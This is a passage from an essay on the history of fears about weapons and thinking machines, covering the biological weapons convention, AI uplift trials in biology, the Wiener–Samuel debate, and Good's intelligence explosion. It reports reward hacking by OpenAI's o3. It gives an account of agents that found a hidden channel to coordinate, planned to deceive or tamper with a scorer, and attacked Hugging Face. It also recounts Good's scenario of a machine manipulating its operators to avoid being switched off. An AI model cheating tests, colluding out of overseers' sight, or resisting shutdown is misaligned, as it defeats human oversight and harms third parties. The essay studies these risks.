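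Military doubts about germ weapons were compatible with the fear that such weapons were cheap, and Lederberg used both in his argument. A country with nuclear missiles loses little by giving up germ weapons, which explains why the Pentagon could accept the decision. Doubts alone would have justified letting the programme shrink quietly. A public renunciation makes more sense if the aim was to discourage other countries or to win credit with critics of the war. The argument about cheap weapons therefore probably mattered, but nobody can say how much of the decision it explains. The prospect of human extinction probably mattered much less.

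### The treaty and the Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first agreement since the Second World War to ban a whole class of weapons, and more than 180 states now belong to it. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. But the convention provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto action.

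Lederberg did not expect this to matter much. In an April 1970 postscript to the published version of his conference speech, *Technology and Peace* (1971), he predicted that most of other countries' motive to pursue the weapons "will have evaporated" after the American renunciation. In Geneva he added that a government could hide the content of a secret programme but would find it very difficult to hide that the programme existed, because its own medical researchers would soon notice, particularly if they worked closely with foreign colleagues.

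The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth for years but learned the programme's scale only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, President Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the programme had continued throughout.

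Lederberg was therefore right about accidents but badly wrong about secrecy. He had also noticed a weakness in Nixon's promise that helps explain the violation. He wrote that if the Soviet Union announced it would do only defensive research, Americans would assume nothing had changed, since no country has a "Department of Offense". Soviet officials apparently reasoned the same way about the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

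### A test of von Neumann's claim

Biology seems to be a counterexample to von Neumann's argument that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to ban only the harmful ones. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Over the next fifty years, biologists still learned to move genes between species, read whole genomes and design vaccines within days.

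A defender of von Neumann could reply that the treaty never separated harmful techniques from useful ones. It bans work done for a hostile purpose but not the knowledge behind it, so a laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine may be legal while an identical laboratory growing it for a weapon is not. Inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart, and the treaty does not provide for any. The Soviet Union also broke the ban, as von Neumann expected of a state that sees military value in a banned technique, and gained whatever advantage there was over states that complied.

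That reply defends his claim about knowledge but not the conclusion he drew from it. He called prohibition a pseudosolution, yet this ban ended the American programme, which had some of the best microbiologists in the world, and gave most other states a reason not to start their own. It did so without the world authority he thought a ban would need. Still, this was an unusually easy case because the leading military power believed it could do without the weapons. The convention is therefore weak evidence that states would give up a technology they expected to decide a war.

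Even honest defensive research carries some of the risk Lederberg described. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before a trial and some experts doubt the finding.

### Biological misuse of AI

AI developers now have the same worry that attacks will become easier to carry out. Several have set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), OpenAI has warned that its models could help people with minimal expertise create biological threats, and Google DeepMind has adopted formal thresholds for high-risk capabilities. Anthropic tested whether its models helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on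 Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that they helped noticeably, and that this contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

The convention forbids certain purposes, but developers of these safeguards have to decide which knowledge to withhold, because a model receives only the words of a request. Von Neumann thought a similar division, between useful and harmful subjects, would break down within ten years. Loose filters miss dangerous requests, but tightening them too far obstructs vaccine research. Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of requests about biological weapons, but a user who is refused can ask again.

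How much the models help depends on the kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the best models approach or exceed experts on many relevant tests, but that the evidence of real-world help is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

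Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together represented the stages of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

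The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no benefit. But one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The researchers had expected about 40 per cent to succeed with AI and 19 per cent without it. Given how few succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

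The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than reading instructions. Lederberg had mostly treated lack of knowledge as the obstacle that would fall. Like Aum Shinrikyo's failure, the trial suggests that lack of practical skill is a separate obstacle, and that the models of 2025 reduced it only a little, if at all.

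Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models have improved and users are learning to use them more effectively. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The participants were beginners, not the people Lederberg feared most. A small state or a well-funded group can hire trained biologists, who know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A trial of beginners cannot show how much AI would help such experts.

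## Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn

Szilard and Lederberg feared what people might deliberately do with a weapon. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a machine carrying out its instructions could do harm that nobody had chosen. He gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. In September the journal printed a reply by Arthur Samuel, who thought there was nothing to fear. Samuel was the IBM engineer who had written the draughts (checkers) program that Wiener used as his main example.

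### Losing track of a machine

Wiener held that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, which may make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Many people took this belief to mean that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing, so they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule humanity. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating.

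Wiener's evidence was Samuel's draughts program. A simple draughts program scores each legal move by adding up its advantages, such as pieces won, freedom to move and command of the board, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It then plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats such a program can use it every time. Samuel's program also stopped periodically to review past games, and changed its weights to favour the advantages associated with winning.

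In a later book Wiener gave an example in which the weights for command, mobility and pieces change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. If one move rates 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, and another rates 1, 3 and 3, the second scores higher under the old weights, by 33 points to 31, but the first scores higher under the new ones, by 33 to 25. The programmer never told the machine to prefer the first move, and he might not have preferred it himself.

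Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. He concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". This confuses two kinds of control, since Samuel could no longer predict the program well enough to beat it but could still switch it off.

Wiener did not think an off switch was enough, because people might not know in time that they should use it. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but understanding it might take longer than the machine needed to act, perhaps even generations. A car may hit a wall before its driver can see the wall and brake. So a machine can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, as long as it is faster. Von Neumann had overlooked this danger in 1955.

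Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but lack the information to know when to use it.

### The wrong purpose

The danger is greatest when the machine is also working towards the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a stock of bottles he could not sell, before he learned that he should have stopped the machines six months earlier. The example illustrates the danger of a badly chosen goal better than the danger of speed, since an owner who checked his stock every week would have noticed the problem in time.

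War combined both problems. Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games scored by people, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a policy that scored well at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

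He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave who is clever enough to be useful and completely obedient, but Wiener thought these two qualities did not go together. He supposed that many Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. Similarly, he thought the rule of machines that Butler had predicted would come nearer as machines became more capable.

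This argument differs from the one about the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by obeying him exactly. Here the philosopher gets his way by disobeying. The comparison shows why an intelligent servant with its own aims would be hard to control. But a human slave has wishes of his own, most obviously to go free, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine should have any.

Near the end of the article, Wiener argued that a scientist sees very little of where his work is leading, because fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life. He called it naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better, but he did not ask his colleagues to stop.

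### What Wiener added in 1964

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener answered the objection that a programmer has built in everything a learning machine does. He agreed that this is true in one sense, but argued that Samuel would have beaten his program easily if he had foreseen all its habits. In fact, Samuel lost to it rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert and had learned to win again with more instruction and practice. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article from October of that year, Burck (1964) wrote instead that the program "now consistently beats him". Perhaps Samuel had improved the program in the meantime.

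Wiener also wrote at greater length about stories of magic, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought learning machines would follow instructions just as literally. A machine programmed to win a war game would try to win even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of winning.

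Engineers hoped to avoid such disasters with failsafe devices, which make a broken machine fail harmlessly. Wiener thought these devices were useful against dangers that people already understood, but nearly useless against unrecognised ones. His example was a remote danger that would exterminate the human race.

He suggested keeping people involved throughout the work. He would not ride in an automatically steered car on its first trial unless it had a handle that let him take over. For machine translation, he proposed that an expert translator mark the machine's work and teach it as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. Developers now do something similar when they train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. He did not discuss the risk that a machine can learn to produce answers that merely look good to the person marking them.

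In February 1964, less than a month before his death, Wiener gave U.S. News & World Report the interview it printed as *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He now blamed people's laziness and worship of gadgets more than the machines' abilities. If people became less intelligent than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He called a robot takeover of the Earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike".

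The interview makes the danger sound easier to avoid than Wiener's 1960 article had, because a lazy owner can start paying attention, whereas in the article he had argued that even attentive people might be too slow. Wiener was less single-minded about machines than his reputation suggests. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he called overpopulation by far the most serious danger then facing mankind.

Like von Neumann, Wiener thought nobody could get rid of the knowledge once it existed. He told the magazine that people who have eaten from the tree of knowledge can do little except go ahead with it. But he said that having a technique is different from using it, and pointed out that nobody is obliged to use a new weapon immediately. He wanted military computers to calculate what would happen if somebody pushed the button under various circumstances, and to advise when not to push it.

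### Samuel's reply

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers treated Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler and reported the retort from Arthur Samuel of IBM. IBM sold computers and had an interest in reassuring the public, but Samuel knew more than anyone about the program in dispute. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, it puts out only what somebody has put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

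According to Burck, Samuel expected programs that modify their own rules, and even machines that design more powerful machines, the possibility on which I. J. Good based his argument in 1965. But he thought that a machine could do none of this until a person had shown it how, and that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine's own performance does. His program beat him because it had a perfect memory and could do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

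If Samuel was right about this, nobody could build a dangerously clever machine by accident, because anyone able to build one would already understand it well enough to control it. The bottle factory would then be an ordinary case of bad instructions, which the owner could fix by giving better ones. The argument is serious, and it would answer Wiener if its premise were true.

Samuel kept to his view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's late preoccupation with automation as almost paranoid and his fears as largely unjustified. By 1981 computers had done much good and caused no catastrophe, but they still followed rules that programmers had written, so their record provided little evidence about the learning machines that had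 worried Wiener. In the same comments, Samuel faulted Wiener for underestimating, in an earlier and more cheerful paper, what computers would be able to do.

### Which parts of the dispute are factual

Wiener and Samuel agreed on more than their tone suggests. Samuel was right that a program's output follows from its instructions and its data, which is compatible with Wiener's correct point that the programmer may not foresee the output or want it. For example, an engineer who writes a program that multiplies has in a sense put in every product it will ever print, but he does not know most of them.

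Evidence cannot easily settle whether a machine has a will. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues were happy to accept the second option. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, told *Fortune* that people are no more and no less determinate than computers. But Wiener's main argument doesn't depend on whether machines have a will, because the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt even though the factory has none.

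Later programs have refuted Samuel's claim that a teacher must understand more than the machine. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its AlphaZero program only the rules of chess and had it play against itself. Within hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program, although none of its makers could have taught anyone to play at that level.

Samuel had allowed for one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost a billion billion dollars. But Burck's own figures, 10 billion cells at 5 cents each and an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each, give a total of only $10.5 billion.

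Engineers did not need to copy the brain. The same article describes the Perceptron, a machine built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which strengthened its own connections when it gave right answers. Today's language models are much larger descendants of that approach. Developers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of weights that determine what the model does, and nobody can read those weights as a list of rules. Samuel's phrase about rules "specified by the programmer", though accurate for draughts programs, describes language models badly. Machines have therefore become more capable without a matching growth in understanding, which Samuel thought could not happen.

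In 1960, Wiener reported that friends of his expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. The forecast proved accurate 23 years later, in 1983, when the Belle computer earned a master's rating.

### Reward hacking

Developers now often train a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If cheating raises the score, this process makes the model more likely to cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the stated measure of success while defeating the measure's purpose. They also use the term more loosely for models that cheat on tests after training.

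In June 2025 the testing organisation METR described several cases in which OpenAI's o3 model cheated. In one, the testers asked for a faster version of a program, and the model wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated. When the testers asked whether such cheating matched the user's intentions, the model said it did not.

That answer doesn't fit Wiener's account well. He blamed disasters of this kind on incomplete communication about the purpose, as with a genie that takes a wish too literally. The model could state what the user wanted but still produced something else. Clearer instructions might not have helped, because its training had apparently rewarded scoring well more reliably than fulfilling the intention behind the score.

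By August 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Such behaviour is not confined to one system, but we can't tell from these incidents how common it is, because nobody has counted the tasks on which agents behaved properly.

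### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a given flaw in target software and return a string of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. The test's developers had accidentally included some tasks in which the flaw could not be exploited.

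According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. While looking, they discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

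Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents instead worked on schemes to deceive the scorer or tamper with its records, and the attack grew out of one of these. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so simply submitting the flag would have worked. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

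METR inferred this motive from the agents' messages and from their written reasoning, which may not fully reveal what drives a model. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 long transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, which they warned were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR says the published account notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent.

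Wiener's argument explains much of this. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued a passing score, an imitation of that purpose. They even tried to satisfy a check that existed only in their own reasoning. Wiener's warning about failsafe devices also applies, because OpenAI tried to isolate the agents but overlooked a channel that nobody had designed for communication.

Human judgment can come too late when there are this many messages to read. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to read 70,000. METR published its account six weeks after the attack, which was fast for an investigation of this size.

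But unlike Wiener's genies, the agents had not misunderstood their task. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside that task and joined in anyway, while at least one called the attack malicious and refused. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. This behaviour looks closer to Wiener's clever slave than to his bottle factory, although METR found no sign that the shared project had a larger aim than getting past the scorer.

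Samuel could still reply that every step followed from an instruction to pass a test. That reply would preserve his claim that machines have only the intentions people give them, but it would not make the machines safe. An agent can derive a harmful plan from a harmless instruction, and the people who gave the instruction may learn of the plan only after the agent has carried it out.

One of the investigators, giving a personal view in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". It is strong evidence that agents can organise large and harmful projects that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI later paused some of its training. To threaten humanity, a system would need an aim that required lasting power and the ability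 to keep that power when people tried to take it away, and the incident demonstrated neither.

A machine with the wrong purpose can do only as much damage as its abilities and its connections to the world allow. Wiener's bottle factory could bankrupt one owner. His war machine could destroy a country because its government had connected it to nuclear weapons, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Wiener gave good reasons to expect accidents as large as the systems people put under machine control. His argument extends to human extinction only if people will put far more under machine control than they have so far, or if a machine could gain powers that nobody gave it.

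## Turing and Good on machines that design better machines

The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, discussed the future of thinking machines on a BBC programme in a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

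In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing raised the danger that machines might supersede humans while explaining why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. Pigs or rats might also supersede humans one day, he said, but the danger from machines was much closer, and if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He was describing humans losing their status rather than their lives, and he proposed no precautions.

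Turing also answered the objection that Arthur Samuel later made to Wiener. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but argued that they need not know what their orders will lead to, just as somebody can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination.

In these talks Turing did not describe machines designing their own successors. Von Neumann had come closer to that idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on LessWrong, quotes his view that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level the process could become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. Von Neumann presented this as a theoretical point, not as a danger.

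### Good's papers of 1959 and 1962

I. J. Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, they could have it design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over every problem of science and technology and nobody needed to work. This might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. IBM issued the paper as a research report in June 1959, six months before Wiener lectured on machines with the wrong purpose.

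Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described how the explosion might begin. He thought the hardest step might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years went into the human form. Going from lizard to baby would cost many times more money, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A footnote to this passage cites a page of a statistical journal from 1951, so Good may have had the idea as early as Turing's talks.

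Good expected major advances in medicine and other sciences every month. He thought the machines would also cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing cheap robots, so they would need to offer political and economic advice to compensate for these problems. He noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one that would replace it, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead. This would remove a possible limit on machine improvement that people worried about losing control might have wanted to keep.

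Good wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. But if the machines merged without their governments' permission, those governments would already have lost control of them. Good did not say how the United Nations would keep control of the merged machine.

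Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling, though he allowed that they might reach one and be useful only for retrieving information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry.

### The argument of 1965

Good's idea became famous through a later paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in a few sentences, which amount to this:

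1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

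The third step depends on what "any person" means. Thousands of specialists design a modern computer chip, using expensive equipment and the results of earlier failures, so a machine that could outthink each of them individually might still be unable to replace them all. Thousands of copies of the machine might solve this, if there were enough computers to run them. The fourth step is harder to defend, because "better" leaves open how much better and how soon.

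The proviso in the last step is circular. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can trust its advice only if it is already obedient. A disobedient machine could give advice that left it in charge, and people would by definition be less able than the machine to spot the flaw.

Good also had to explain why anyone would pay for such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He seems to have had little basis for the factor of two, which resembles his earlier guess about the baby Newton.

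By then Good was more cautious about dates. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He predicted its design more accurately. He expected vast artificial neural circuitry with many parts working at once, and today's leading AI systems are built that way.

### Why Good wanted haste

In his 1965 paper, Good urged people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." People who quote the paper as an early warning usually leave that sentence out.

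In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that writers almost always drop both this sentence and the proviso about docility. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) ends the quotation just before the proviso. *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge, keeps the proviso but begins the quotation after the call for haste.

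Good gave few reasons for the hurry. He wrote that the machines would create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". He called the matter very real and urgent. Barrat suggests that Good was thinking of the arms race, the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy, and that he had learned during the war that a machine could help save a country.

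The dates support only part of this. The arms race was about ten years old when Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, so it may have influenced the idea, but the missile crisis and Kennedy's death came later. According to a note in the paper, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave the first talk the paper was based on in October 1962, the month of the missile crisis, and finished a draft the following April, before Kennedy's death. The crisis may therefore have added to his sense of urgency, but Kennedy's death could have affected only the slight changes he made in May 1964.

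Whether it makes sense to hurry depends on how dangerous the world is without the machine and how much safer a delay would make the machine. Suppose that other dangers carry a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, that a successful machine would end them, and that a machine built now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Building it now gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. Waiting ten years raises that chance to about 86 per cent (0.99^10 × 0.95) if preparation cuts the machine's own risk to 5 per cent, but lowers it to about 77 per cent if preparation cuts the risk only to 15 per cent. Good did not attempt this comparison. Later studies suggest that even a full nuclear war would leave survivors, so the yearly risk of extinction from other dangers was probably well below 1 per cent, which weakens the case for hurrying.

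The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument again in 1988, after the Cold War scare had passed. He wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that people have little choice except to build them because a deadly virus or an asteroid will arrive sooner or later. The dangers he named are mostly less immediate than Good's. Large asteroids, for example, strike so rarely that a century of preparation before building the machines would add very little risk.

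### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers of the machine. He wrote that even if the machine had only a small chance of arriving soon, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to start. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, probably the first organisation devoted to the problem, began work in 2000 under another name.

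Good also considered the off switch that Turing mentioned. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and have them well paid. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians. Each move uses influence that the machine's owners have willingly given it, so it never has to break out. Good assumed, without explaining why in this passage, that the machine would want to stay switched on.

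In the same paper he considered a world where people had died out and machines carried on without them. He valued this world at zero if the machines were not conscious. He still thought it preferable to many human societies, which he valued below zero because most of their members had lived in misery. By this measure extinction would sometimes be an improvement, which may help explain why he discussed it so calmly.

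According to Barrat, Good changed his mind late in life. In 1998 Good wrote a short autobiography in the third person for a computing award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good quoted his sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

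Barrat appears to be the only source for this note, and Good wrote of a suspicion rather than a conclusion. His reason was international competition, and he did not claim to have learned anything new about machines. He had already known about that competition in 1962, when he hoped the American and Soviet machines would make peace by themselves. Others had drawn the gloomier conclusion earlier. In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that a country would get worse advice if it withheld information from its machine, but would give up control if it withheld nothing. Cade thought some country would eventually give up control, because a country led by such a machine would come to dominate the rest.

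### Does an explosion follow?

A series of machines that each design a better one might still improve very little overall. Suppose the first redesign brings a 10 per cent improvement, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's term for the premise that would rule this out, the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

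A simple equation helps to show how much depends on this premise:

dI/dt = cI^a

Here I is the machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it improves, and c sets the overall speed. The exponent a describes how strongly intelligence speeds up its own improvement, so doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^a. The table starts with I = 1 and c = 0.1 per year, so intelligence at first grows by 10 per cent a year.

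| Value of a | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When a is below 1, intelligence keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is 1, growth is exponential. When a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the last row intelligence would be infinite after ten years. This is the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster predicted for population, and here too something would have to stop the growth before it reached infinity.

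The value of c can matter as much as the value of a. If a is 1.1 and c stays at 0.1, growth runs away, but intelligence still takes about 50 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with 69 years under exponential growth. If a is only 0.5 but c is 10, intelligence becomes 36 times greater in the first year. Machines could therefore leave people far behind, as Good expected, without an explosion in the mathematical sense. An explosion could also be in its early stages for decades without anyone being able to tell.

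The equation also requires a unit of intelligence, and there isn't one. Researchers can count a model's errors or measure the length of the tasks it completes, but a curve that is exponential on one scale can be a straight line on another. An estimate of *a* therefore applies only to the measure used to calculate it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of delays with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. For every 10,000 neutrons in one generation there were 10,006 in the next. The reaction doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this and could pull out the control rod a little at a time, but nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI.

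Yudkowsky thinks the returns to intelligence may be high. As evidence he cites human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. This suggests that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better, though he admits the argument is incredibly oversimplified. But natural selection made those improvements, and it did not become more capable as brains grew, so the example gives no direct evidence about a designer that improves itself.

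### What could hold the exponent down

An AI that does research must test its ideas, and some tests, such as a drug trial that follows patients for a year, take the same time however clever the AI is. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that the only supply is slow, laborious contact with the real world. He therefore expects that automated research inside a data centre would not by itself produce a machine superior at everything. His argument, which he himself calls bombastic, is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. AI research uses those skills most, so machines might become much better at improving themselves long before they became better at medicine or diplomacy.

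Computing power is another limit. Developers learn whether a training method works by training models with it, which occupies expensive chips. Suppose progress depends equally on the quality of ideas and the number of experiments, so that dI/dt = cI^0.5 K^0.5, where K is computing power. If K is constant, a is 0.5 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If K grows in proportion to I, perhaps because better models earn more money to buy chips, a is effectively 1. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could get far more out of existing hardware by rewriting its own software, or could buy or steal access to other people's machines. Better software would help only until the AI ran out of improvements, though by then it might be able to design new hardware.

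Problems also tend to get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A population of AI researchers would have to grow or improve faster than the problems got harder. An editor of the book that contained Good's 1962 paper had already suggested, in a note at the end, that some scientific problems might take even a very capable machine a very long time.

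### AI research done by AI

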